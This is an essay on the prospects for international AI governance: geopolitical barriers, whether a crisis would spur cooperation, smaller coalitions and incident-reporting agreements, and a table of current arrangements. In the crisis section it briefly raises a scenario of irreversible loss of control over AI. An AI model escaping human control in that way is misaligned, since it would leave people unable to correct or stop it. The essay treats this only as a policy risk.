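The first obstacle to international regulation is geopolitical. The United States sees no need for an international agreement because it can regulate its own companies. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Other countries depend on the United States, China or both.

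International institutions are also weak. Most can't enforce rules on powerful states or companies, and the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken its agreements. Governments know much less than the companies they would have to regulate. Chatham House compares an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to carry out and enforce its AI Act. Countries also increasingly disagree about basic facts and whose evidence to trust.

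The first reason is weaker than it looks because a national law can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so the United States could still gain from an agreement that covers both. Inspectors can also do some useful checks, such as counting chips, without access to model weights. China might refuse those checks too, but its objection to exposing weights wouldn't apply to them.

The spending comparison also exaggerates the problem. Regulators don't have to match the budgets of the firms they regulate. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear material around the world on a small budget. But regulators do need skilled staff and legal access, which most governments lack. The last two reasons for pessimism, distrust and weak institutions, are harder to answer.

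The historical evidence for the crisis theory is mixed. The Chernobyl disaster led governments to accept a duty to report nuclear accidents, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to stronger inspections. But the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on international control of atomic energy even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there.

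The effect of a crisis on cooperation would depend heavily on its type. An accident inside one company's data centre might persuade China and the United States that they shared a problem. A cyberattack that each blamed on the other would give them more reason to race. If the first crisis were an irreversible loss of control over AI, an agreement afterwards would be no use. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan because many of the tools for checking compliance still need years of research.

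### The case for smaller agreements

The other Chatham House comment, from August, is more optimistic about what countries can do without a crisis. It supports a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect existing initiatives without becoming a world regulator. Smaller coalitions would work on particular problems and offer their results to everyone else.

Some coalitions could share computing power, as Brazil plans to do through 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Others could agree on how to label AI-generated images or detect deepfakes. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. A developer could then show one set of test results to several regulators, which would save small companies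 money.

Several pieces of AI governance already exist. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a voluntary reporting framework, which officials updated in May, and the OECD has a common way of classifying AI incidents. European standards bodies have approved the first standard in a series that supports the AI Act. According to Tanner and colleagues, California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

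Efforts to govern AI have also had setbacks. The European Union has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. At the G7's Évian summit, companies offered to help write standards, and the leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima process in their texts.

More seriously, the agreements that are easiest to reach leave out the states that matter most for frontier AI. Chatham House concedes that the Dialogue of Dialogues can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. The table shows how far the main international arrangements are from having that power.

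| Arrangement | United States | China | Binding rules on frontier developers | International inspections of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Two members, as individuals | Two members, as individuals | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | Has not signed | Left largely to each government | No |
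| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host | None so far | None so far |
| Pax Silica | Leads it | Not a member | No | No |

Participants in the Tanner discussion suggested narrow subjects on which the United States and China could cooperate, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models and reporting risks to the financial system. Both countries would benefit from a warning that criminals were attacking banks with a widely used model, and neither would have to open its best laboratory to the other. A shared emergency contact and an agreed incident form would make cooperation faster in a crisis, even if they never led to a treaty.

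Governments can also use smaller agreements as a substitute for harder ones, pointing to the meetings they attend and the forms they have harmonised while their companies continue as before. One test is whether an agreement requires a leading developer to disclose, delay or change anything it otherwise would not have. A deadline for telling foreign governments about breaches of their systems passes this test, unlike shared terminology, and would have helped Australia in June.

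### Feasible and desirable

The events of 2026 make a binding world treaty on frontier AI look unlikely in the next year or two. The United States opposes global governance, China is building its own organisation, and no body that includes both can make rules for their companies. The UN Security Council can make binding decisions, but either country can veto them.

However, powerful governments may oppose a good international rule because it would make them give up a lead or because they don't trust their rivals to obey it, so their opposition isn't evidence that international rules would be harmful. In the earlier invented example of two countries, an observer who saw only their refusals might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was worthless.

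An agreement that governments could reach may still be undesirable. The United States and China, for example, might agree to share control of advanced chips and keep all other countries out. That could be more feasible than a fair treaty and still seriously harm those countries.

Feasibility is more useful for deciding what to work on first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong treaty would be worth 100 and has a 5% chance of success, while an agreement on reporting incidents would be worth 8 and has a 75% chance. The expected value of working on the treaty is then 5, and that of working on the smaller agreement is 6. If a crisis or a change of government raised the treaty's chance to 10%, its expected value would rise to 10 and it would become the better one to work on first.

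Those chances can change quickly. In its crisis argument, published in March 2026, Chatham House described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers and expected that to change within 24 months. By November, the US government had forced a company to withdraw its best models, and the British prime minister was calling for a worldwide agreement on human control.
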